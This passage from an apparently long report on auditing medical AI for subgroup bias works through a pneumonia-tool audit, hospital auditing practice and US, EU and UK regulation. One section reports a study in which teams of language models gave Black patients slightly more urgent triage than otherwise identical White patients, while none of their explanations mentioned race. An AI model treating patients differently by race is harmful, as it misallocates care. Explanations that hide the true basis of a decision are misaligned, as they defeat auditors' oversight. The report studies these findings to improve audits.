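They will also compare men with women within each hospital. At B, with about 100 cases of each sex, they can reliably detect only gaps of 15 points or more, so they agree to list smaller ones as unresolved. Finally, they write down what each result will lead to:

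| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The tool meets every limit | Release, with monitoring and a hard stop |
| It fails only in a group that staff can recognise before the X-ray reaches it | Restriction: that group stays in the ordinary queue |
| The AUC falls too far on the matched set | Repair, then a new audit on new patients |
| A repaired version still fails at every hospital | Refusal |

The results, which follow from the assumptions of the earlier example, are:

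| Test patients | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B pooled | 0.89 | 91% | 69% |
| A and B, matched by hospital | 0.77 | 91% | 34% |
| A only | 0.80 | 96% | 29% |
| B only | 0.80 | 20% | 98% |
| C only | 0.80 | 20% | 98% |

The brochure was accurate about the pooled data, but the tool catches only 41 of the 200 pneumonia cases at B. At A, it sends 78% of all X-rays to the front of the queue, which is too many for useful triage. Hospital C uses the same make of scanner as B, so its patients also get low scores. A buyer who looked only at the AUC of 0.80 at C might consider this a decent external validation, even though the tool misses four in five pneumonia cases there.

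Restricting where the tool is used won't help, because it fails at least one limit at every hospital. The AUC has fallen by 0.12 on the matched set, so the developer retrains the network on data in which the hospital and the label are unrelated. Even if this works perfectly, which is optimistic, the AUC is 0.80 everywhere, and a threshold that gives 90% sensitivity gives 46% specificity. The retrained tool fails at every hospital, and the hospitals refuse it. The developer needs a network that is better at detecting pneumonia, and the scanner marks had concealed this.

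Agreeing on the limits in advance matters most at the end of the audit. By then the developer has paid for a repair and the hospitals have spent months on the work, so they might start to see 46% as acceptable.

### Who audits, and what they can see

A developer auditing its own model has the most access, but it also has a product to sell and usually chooses the test data. A hospital knows its own patients and care pathway, but it may be reluctant to find fault with something it has already bought. An independent body has less at stake, but it needs permission from the developer and data from the hospitals. Liu and colleagues leave open who should audit, but recommend that developers and users do it together. They argue that access to the code adds little if auditors can run new cases through the model, and that developers should provide a way to do so.

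That is easiest to obtain before the sale. Runquist offers health systems a checklist for auditing a tool before buying it, sample contract clauses that require the vendor to be open, and a lighter version for small hospitals.

Local data are worth the effort to obtain. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) examined existing models for predicting hospital readmission in Maryland and Florida. In this audit, retraining the US Medicare agency's model on local data improved its predictions and reduced its bias between groups. Results also varied widely between hospitals, so a statewide audit would not be enough to judge a model at any one hospital.

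Few people have the skills to audit medical AI, so conflicts of interest are hard to avoid. Ben Glocker, who helped design the medical algorithmic audit, declared part-time jobs at two medical AI companies. Hospitals can have conflicts too. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* compares a model built by Stanford with one from Epic. Both identify patients with whom doctors should discuss end-of-life care. In hospital medicine, the sensitivity was 0.69 for Stanford's model and 0.20 for Epic's. But Stanford's model flagged 38% of patients and Epic's flagged 11%, so part of the difference comes from the choice of threshold. An independent auditor could have compared the models at thresholds that flagged the same number of patients.

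The Stanford audit found no difference in performance by sex, but both models had lower sensitivity for Hispanic or Latino men whose race was recorded as "Other". That label gives little information about these patients, so the gap is hard to explain or repair. Alderman and colleagues ask dataset creators to state how many people they recorded as "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say", and why. They prefer attributes that patients reported themselves. Where such details could identify or endanger someone, they recommend publishing only group totals.

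An auditor should keep patients with no recorded ethnicity as a separate group and calculate how much they could change the result. Suppose a tool catches 90 of 100 pneumonia patients recorded as Black, and 30 of 50 with no recorded ethnicity. If all 20 missed patients in the second group were Black, and none of the others were, the sensitivity for Black patients would be 90 out of 120, or 75%. If the tool passes only when the auditor leaves out the unrecorded patients, the hospital needs better records before it can draw a conclusion.

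### Whether hospitals audit their tools

Most American hospitals that use predictive AI report some checking for bias. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a national survey. In 2024, 57% of these hospitals had checked all or most of their models for bias, up from 44% in 2023, and another 17% had checked some or a few. About 5% had checked none. In the other 21%, the respondent did not know, even though the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology.

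These figures are probably too high. About half of the hospitals responded, and they reported on their own practice. A "yes" could mean a full subgroup analysis or a glance at the vendor's summary. Three-quarters of hospitals named more than one party as accountable for evaluating the models, which may mean that the review is thorough or that each party leaves it to the others.

Large hospitals and those in hospital chains were more likely to check for bias locally. The University of Minnesota reports that hospitals with more money and expertise were more likely to evaluate their models, while poorer ones buy off-the-shelf products that may not suit their patients. The hospitals least able to audit a model may therefore be the most likely to have one that doesn't suit their patients.

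Use has grown since then. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI in 2025 and 55% used it to help interpret medical images. Of the hospitals that used it for images, 73% relied entirely on tools from outside their records vendor. At those hospitals, an audit that covers only the models built into the records system would miss every imaging tool.

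### When every part passes but the system does not

Hospitals are also starting to consider teams of language models that discuss a case before deciding. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, October 2026) shows that an audit that tests each model separately and compares the team's accuracy between groups can miss a consistent difference in treatment.

The researchers took 120 real emergency cases from one hospital database and wrote several versions of each, identical except for the patient's race ("a 47-year-old Black male", for example). Five copies of a language model each gave a triage level, from 1 (most urgent) to 5, along with decisions on tests, admission and pain relief. The copies then revised their answers twice after reading answers from other copies, and a final call to the model merged them into one decision. They tested five openly available models with four arrangements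 of which copies could read which answers, and ran each of the 20 combinations three times.

For 60 of the cases, the team's triage level could be compared with the correct one. The average error for the Black and White versions differed by at most 0.044 levels in every combination, so a check of accuracy by race would have found nothing. Yet in all 20 combinations the Black version got a more urgent triage level on average, by 0.019 to 0.069 levels. With one model, Llama, 70 of 1,440 paired decisions differed by race, and all 70 gave the Black patient the more urgent level.

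A gap of 0.05 levels is small, equivalent to moving one patient in 20 up by one level. Wang and colleagues argue that it still matters, because more urgent care for one group takes staff away from patients who may need them more. The 20 combinations are weaker evidence than 20 separate studies, since they all use the same 120 cases, and the paper gives no significance tests. However, 57 of the 60 runs favoured the Black version, and the other three showed no gap.

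This would be hard to detect by comparing the averages of separate groups. If triage levels vary between patients with a standard deviation of 0.7, finding a gap of 0.05 takes about 3,000 patients in each group, and the groups would have to be equally ill. Pairing removes the differences between patients, so 120 cases were enough to reveal a pattern.

Several obvious fixes failed. Instructing the final step to ignore race, or deleting race from the text it received, changed the gap by no more than about 0.02, because the five earlier answers already contained the difference. Warning every copy against stereotypes widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. Reading the models' explanations would not have helped either. In a rerun with two of the models, none of the 1,983 explanations for decisions that differed by race mentioned race.

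Deleting race from the text that every copy received closed the gap, with about the same accuracy. The gap had to close because the versions of the patient were then identical, but other details in a real record can still reveal a patient's race. Wang and colleagues prefer to give each of the five copies a different version of the patient. They report that this cut the gap by 67% to 94% when every copy could read all the others' answers. However, that figure compares the gap between copies inside the mixed team with the gap in the final decisions of ordinary teams, so it overstates what is known about the benefit to patients. When the copies worked in a chain, each reading only the previous copy's answer, the gap often grew.

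Auditors should run the complete system on paired versions of the same patient's data that differ only in the attribute being tested, then compare the final decisions. This is easy when the attribute is a word in a text. An X-ray has no such word to change, so an auditor of an image model needs matched patients or generated images instead.

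## What regulators expect on subgroup performance

The hospitals in the worked audit could refuse a tool because they had set their own limits. A regulator decides before any hospital can buy the product, usually based on tests that the manufacturer ran. Some of what regulators expect is required by law. Much more of it is guidance, which explains how an agency interprets the law and leaves a company free to comply in another way. The rest is voluntary principles. All three use similar language about representative data and subgroups, but the source of an expectation determines whether it is binding.

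### Which products American device law covers

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. It has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices since 1995, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most are in class II, for moderate risk, and reached the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. A new kind of low- or moderate-risk product can go through a De Novo request instead, and a class III device needs full premarket approval, with clinical evidence.

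Equivalence is a comparison with an older product. If nobody measured the older product's sensitivity in Black patients, or on a particular make of scanner, equivalence gives little reassurance about the new product's sensitivity there.

The FDA does not review some software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes programs for administrative support from device law, along with some software that gives doctors recommendations, provided that the doctor can independently review the basis for them. The cost-prediction algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied is probably excluded too, since it ranks patients for extra appointments and does not diagnose anything.

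### Binding rules that mention confounders

For a class II device, the FDA can set "special controls", which are legal requirements for one type of product. Two sets of these controls for imaging software deal directly with confounding, and both are in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, codified in January 2020, covers programs that help doctors judge whether a lesion is cancer. *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan*, codified in June 2026, covers programs that take measurements from images. A "change control plan" is an advance agreement with the FDA on how the manufacturer may later modify the product.

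Both rules require, in nearly the same words, that the test set contain enough cases from "important cohorts" to estimate the device's performance, with a confidence interval, in each one. The examples are cohorts defined by clinically relevant confounders, other diseases, effect modifiers (variables that change how well the device works) or how the images were taken. The 2026 rule also requires the test data to be independent of the training data, and the manufacturer must describe the cohorts in the training data. Both rules require the label to summarise the results by relevant confounders, and the 2020 rule gives imaging equipment as one example.

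Neither rule lists race, sex or age among its examples of test cohorts. The lists are only examples, so a reviewer could still ask for demographic cohorts, and the 2026 rule does include demographics in its requirements for the label and the description of the training data. Still, the rules mention the scanner more plainly than race, which is surprising given how much of the public debate is about race.

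FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software* (2026), the order that created the newer rule, explains that a product must comply with the special controls to belong to class II. Otherwise it automatically falls into class III. The order arose from a request by Caption Health, whose software estimates what share of its blood the heart pumps out with each beat. The FDA classified that product in February 2023, and the controls have applied since then, although the agency did not add them to the published regulations until June 2026.

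The weakness of both rules is that they set no minimum performance for any cohort and no maximum gap between cohorts. The manufacturer must measure and report performance, and the reviewer judges whether the results are good enough. The manufacturer also proposes which confounders are "clinically relevant". Each rule covers one type of product, so a triage tool or a sepsis alert needs its own rule.

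### The January 2025 draft guidance

The FDA's most detailed advice on subgroup performance is in a draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). Every page is marked "Not for Implementation", and "should" in the text means that the agency recommends something without requiring it. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the "B-list", which the agency works through if resources permit. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that finishing it was now among the top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. No report of a final version had appeared by early December 2026.

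The draft, like the shortcut studies, describes how a model can learn features that are particular to a scanner, clinic or patient group and have little to do with the disease. For example, every diseased patient in a dataset may have been imaged on the same machine, or a set of melanoma photographs may include a ruler. The FDA adds that such a shortcut is especially hard to find if the test data contain the same confounder as the training data. Even with representative data, a shortcut can arise when different patient groups tend to come from different sites.

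Its recommendations on data follow from this:

- Test data should generally come from sites that supplied no development data, and the developers should have no access to them.
- A single test site is generally not enough. At least three geographically diverse American sites "may be appropriate".
- A manufacturer that tests on foreign patients should explain how they, their disease and their care compare with those in the United States.
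- If clinicians determined the true diagnosis, the submission should describe what information they had, whether they worked blind and how often they disagreed.
- If demographic data are missing, the manufacturer should explain why, and how it has controlled the risk of not having a subgroup analysis.

The manufacturer should also specify its subgroup analysis before the test. The suggested attributes are sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, clinical site, imaging equipment, user skill where it matters, and "other relevant confounding factors". The label should report performance for the important subgroups at each operating threshold the device offers, with confidence intervals.

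The agency is more lenient about sample size. It expects enough patients for a statistically sound result only in subgroups about which the manufacturer makes a specific claim. For the others, it accepts "reasonable numbers." Suppose a device has an overall sensitivity of 90% and catches 20 of the 25 diseased patients in one subgroup. Its measured sensitivity there is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 61% to 91%. That is compatible with no gap between the subgroup and the overall figure, and with a gap of nearly 30 points. Including the interval on the label would at least show this uncertainty, but a manufacturer that makes no claims about subgroups has little reason to find out more.

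The FDA notes that poor results in a subgroup could make a device unsafe for that group and so narrow the population for which the agency authorises it. It also warns that telling users about a significant risk in some patients may not be enough to control that risk. This position is stronger than simple disclosure, and it would matter a good deal if it remains in the final text.

Requirements for monitoring after sale are weaker. The draft describes what a good monitoring plan would track, including changes in prevalence, patient demographics and input data. But the agency generally does not require such a plan for a 510(k), the route that most AI devices take. When the FDA (2020) reclassified software that analyses medical images, a commenter who supported the change asked it to consider requiring data collection after sale. The two imaging rules described above contain no such requirement.

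### Pulse oximeters

Pulse oximeters, which read too high on dark skin, have their own draft guidance from the same week of January 2025. According to the trade magazine OR Manager (2025), the draft aims to improve accuracy on darker skin through new advice on study design and data collection. The 2013 guidance that the draft would replace suggests a study of as few as ten healthy adults, including at least two with dark skin or 15% of the group, whichever is more. Two people are too few to reveal a bias of one or two percentage points. The draft raises the minimum to 150 participants, spread across the range of skin tones.

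This guidance is not final either. It was "under construction" on the agency's list for fiscal 2026, and Taylor reports that finalising it is a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027. Any error in oximeter readings therefore still carries over into a model that uses them, and the manufacturer of the AI software has no say in how another company's oximeter was tested.

### Generative devices

A generative model produces text or images instead of a score, so there may be no threshold at which to count its errors. On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that contain such models and asked for comments on risk assessment, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes the approach under discussion as "competency-based".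 The discussion paper imposes no duties, but the agency plans to draft guidance on the subject in fiscal 2027.

By June 2026 the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device, according to the Congressional Research Service. In March the FDA had given a patient app from the company RecovryAI a "breakthrough" designation, a status that offers faster review but does not allow the company to sell the app.

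The proposed framework classifies devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. Both are sensible measures of risk, but neither reflects whether a device's errors fall evenly on patients. A team of language models that gives otherwise identical Black and White patients different triage levels, as in the emergency cases described earlier, would be classified the same way as one that treats them alike. Subgroup testing would have to be part of the evidence the agency requires at each level, which is still undecided.

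### Two American rules outside device law

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, including nearly all hospitals. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule applying this ban to "patient care decision support tools", from paper flowcharts to neural networks. Hospitals had until May 2025 to start making reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each.

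In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity but left its duty on decision tools in place. Federal policy has been moving towards lighter requirements, so a hospital should check the current text of the regulation (45 CFR 92.210) before relying on it.

Even at full strength, the duty to search for risky tools covers only those that use one of the listed attributes as an input, which an X-ray network does not. The model in the two-hospital example missed far more pneumonia in one social group although group was not an input, and the cost-prediction algorithm did not use race either. The rule's general ban on discrimination might still apply to such tools, but nobody would have been required to look for them.

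The other rule is about transparency in health-record software. From January 2025, companies with federally certified products had to give users a set of facts about the predictive tools they supplied, including how the developer had tested them for validity and fairness. The rule required only disclosure, so a vendor could comply by stating that it had no information on fairness. In December 2025, the office that certifies the software proposed removing these "model card" requirements as part of a deregulatory package. Whether they still apply depends on the outcome of that proposal.

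### European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law, but its main requirements for medical devices do not apply yet. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU product law requires an independent body to certify the device. Most diagnostic software meets these criteria. Three of the Act's articles are relevant to subgroup performance.

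Article 10 requires developers to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. They must also reflect the geographical and functional setting of use, as far as the purpose requires.

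Article 13 requires instructions for users to give the system's accuracy, its known limitations and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups of people. The phrase "when appropriate" is open to broad interpretation. For example, a developer might argue that a breakdown by ethnicity is not appropriate because its hospitals did not record ethnicity.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. For systems that keep learning after sale, developers must also guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become the next round's training data. The Act sets no numerical thresholds for these requirements. Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail. Following them will be voluntary, but a developer that does so is legally presumed to comply.

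Regulation 2026/1744, which amended the Act in 2026, moved the start of duties for AI in medical devices to 2 August 2028. It also added Article 4a, which allows developers to use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias where this is strictly necessary. An auditor cannot compare sensitivity between ethnic groups without knowing each patient's ethnic group, and EU data-protection law puts special restrictions on data about ethnic origin and health, though not on age or sex. The Act's original text gave a similar permission for high-risk systems, provided that synthetic or anonymised data would not be sufficient and that the developer deleted the sensitive data after correcting the bias.

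Article 4a permits developers to use ethnicity data, but they will have none to analyse where hospitals do not record it, unless somebody asks the patients.

The amendment left medical devices within the AI Act's full scope. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving them to the part of the Act for products such as cars and aircraft, where the requirements take effect only through later rules for each sector. Articles 10, 13 and 15 would then not have applied to devices directly. The proposal would also revise device law as a whole, and it needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments to take effect.

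Until August 2028, the binding European text for a diagnostic network is the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. Manufacturers must specify the device's target groups, support its performance with a clinical evaluation and keep collecting data after it is sold. A certifier can interpret these duties as including subgroup testing, but the Regulation does not require sensitivity figures by sex, ethnicity or scanner.

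### United Kingdom and international principles

Great Britain's binding rules, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, contain nothing specific on the subgroup performance of AI. Amendments to them that took effect in June 2025 strengthened manufacturers' duties to collect safety data after sale. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has otherwise relied on guidance and pilot schemes. Northern Ireland follows EU device law.

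In March 2024 the British government published an independent review it had commissioned on equity in medical devices, covering pulse oximeters, AI-enabled devices and genetic risk scores. On AI, the review recommended that developers be open about how diverse, complete and accurate their data are, and that the National Health Service use its purchasing power to favour equitable devices. When it published the review, the government said the MHRA was now asking applicants to describe how they would address bias, which is a request in an application process and not a legal standard.

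Purchasing may prove more effective than legislation. A health service that buys for most of a country can require subgroup results in its contracts without waiting for Parliament. The contract clauses that Runquist offers American hospitals would do the same, one buyer at a time.

British and American regulators are also looking for frameworks that better suit generative products, and discussed this at a conference in Boston in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

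The closest thing to a common international position is a set of ten principles for good machine learning practice, which the International Medical Device Regulators Forum issued in January 2025. They build on a 2021 version by the American, Canadian and British regulators. Under these principles, datasets should represent the intended patients, and training data should be independent of test data, with patients, equipment and sites considered as possible sources of dependence. Testing should take into account important subgroups and potential confounding factors. The principles are voluntary and each is about a paragraph long, so they are useful mainly for showing what regulators agree on.

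### What evidence devices arrive with

Few AI devices reach the American market with evidence from a prospective trial, which enrols patients and then follows them. The 510(k) route requires equivalence to an older product, which a manufacturer can usually show without such a trial.

A manufacturer can still test a network on archived images with known diagnoses, and an archive may well be the better source for comparing subgroups. The comparison can require hundreds of diseased patients in each group, and finding them in ten years of records is far easier than waiting for them to arrive.

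Recorded data cannot show whether a device helps patients. The Epic sepsis model did well on such data partly because doctors had already started treating many of the patients it flagged. A trial in which only some wards received the alerts would have shown whether patients did better with them. It could also reveal disparities that sensitivity doesn't measure, such as doctors acting on the same alert more often for one group than for another.

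The public also cannot check most of the archive tests. The scoping review of radiology software found that published studies of commercial products rarely report subgroup results. The FDA may have seen better data than it publishes, because its public summaries leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In the 2025 draft, the agency recommends that these summaries describe the demographics of the training and test data and compare them with the intended patients. That would help buyers judge whether a device suits their patients, but the recommended contents do not include the device's sensitivity in each group.

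Congress required the FDA to assess whether it needs new legal powers to monitor how AI devices perform in use. In September 2025, the agency asked for public comments on how to measure that performance. The Congressional Research Service reports that some stakeholders want the FDA to have new powers, while others consider its current ones adequate.

### Industry's objections

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two-axis idea but warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools, discourage investment and give other countries the lead in medical AI. The warning covers errors "in either direction", so it is not simply an argument for less regulation. The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI* article, and *How should the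 FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that they came from patients and healthcare providers as well as manufacturers.

Suppose a regulator required manufacturers to run studies that could detect a ten-point gap in sensitivity across five racial groups. For a disease with a prevalence of 5%, each study would need about 1,000 patients with the disease, or 20,000 patients in total if the manufacturer enrolled people without selecting for the disease. Splitting each racial group by sex would double these numbers, and splitting by scanner as well would multiply them again. For a rare disease, there may not be enough patients in any one country.

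A manufacturer can, however, measure sensitivity on diseased patients picked from archives, without the other 19,000. It can also use the same patients to test performance by sex, race and scanner, as long as it does not need results for every combination. In its draft, the FDA asks for statistical power only where the company makes a claim. If the disease is too rare for a precise estimate, reporting a wide confidence interval on the label costs almost nothing and is more honest than leaving the group out.

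If a manufacturer does not measure sensitivity by scanner, every hospital that buys the product has to do it instead, and small hospitals usually can't.

Some companies have asked for relief from review. In 2026 the FDA rejected a petition to partly exempt certain radiology software from the 510(k) process, as RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported. An exemption would have removed the main occasion when someone outside the company looks at the test data. The special controls also cost industry less than full premarket approval. When the FDA put Caption Health's type of product into class II, it gave reducing the regulatory burden as one reason, because later manufacturers can use the 510(k) route instead.

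### Whether any rule would catch a scanner

The pneumonia tool from the worked audit is a good test of these texts because its network combines real lung signs with marks that reveal the scanner, and no demographic attribute is involved.

Suppose the manufacturer follows the advice to test at new sites and chooses hospitals D and E. Hospital D has a busy emergency department, a pneumonia prevalence of 30% and the same make of scanner as A. Hospital E has a prevalence of 2% and the same make as B. This is plausible, since large emergency hospitals may well buy similar equipment. With 10,000 X-rays from each, the pooled results match the brochure exactly, although neither hospital supplied training data. But the tool fails as it did at A and B, flagging most of the healthy patients at D and missing four in five pneumonia cases at E. Testing at independent sites does not expose the shortcut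 here because the new sites have the same confounder, but breaking the results down by site or equipment does. A breakdown by sex or race might show a gap if patients of different groups went to different hospitals, but it would not reveal the cause.

So the useful question about each text is whether it leads to separate results for each site or make of scanner.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Effect on a scanner shortcut |
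|---|---|---|
| Special controls for two types of imaging software (US) | Binding | Requires estimates by image acquisition and relevant confounders |
| FDA draft guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft, not binding | Recommends results by site and equipment |
| Section 1557 rule on decision tools (US) | Final rule of 2024, open to change | None, unless the tool uses a protected attribute as an input |
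| AI Act, Articles 10, 13 and 15 (EU) | Law, but applies to devices from 2 August 2028 | Requires a search for biases that affect health, without naming equipment |
| Medical Device Regulation (EU) | Binding | Requires adequate performance for the intended use, with no set breakdown |
| Medical Devices Regulations 2002 (Great Britain) | Binding | No specific requirement |
| International good practice principles | Voluntary | Mention confounding factors and site effects |

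The American imaging rules would probably catch this failure, if they covered this type of product. The EU's Article 10 should catch it too, because missing 80% of pneumonia cases at one hospital is plainly a bias that affects health. But the developer is the one who searches for such biases, and would have to think of checking the scanner. Article 13 would not help much, since its performance breakdown covers groups of people, not makes of scanner.

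Subgroup results are harder to report for confounders that nobody records. A manufacturer can read the scanner's make from the image file, but it can report results by surgical ink, rulers or chest drains only if somebody has labelled the test images for them. The FDA's draft mentions rulers as an example of a confounder in the training data. Its suggested subgroups do not include treatment, so a pneumothorax detector that relies on seeing chest drains could pass at three new hospitals, with good results for both sexes and every scanner. A reviewer could ask for results on undrained patients under the heading of "other relevant confounding factors", but would have no particular reason to without knowing of the chest-drain studies.
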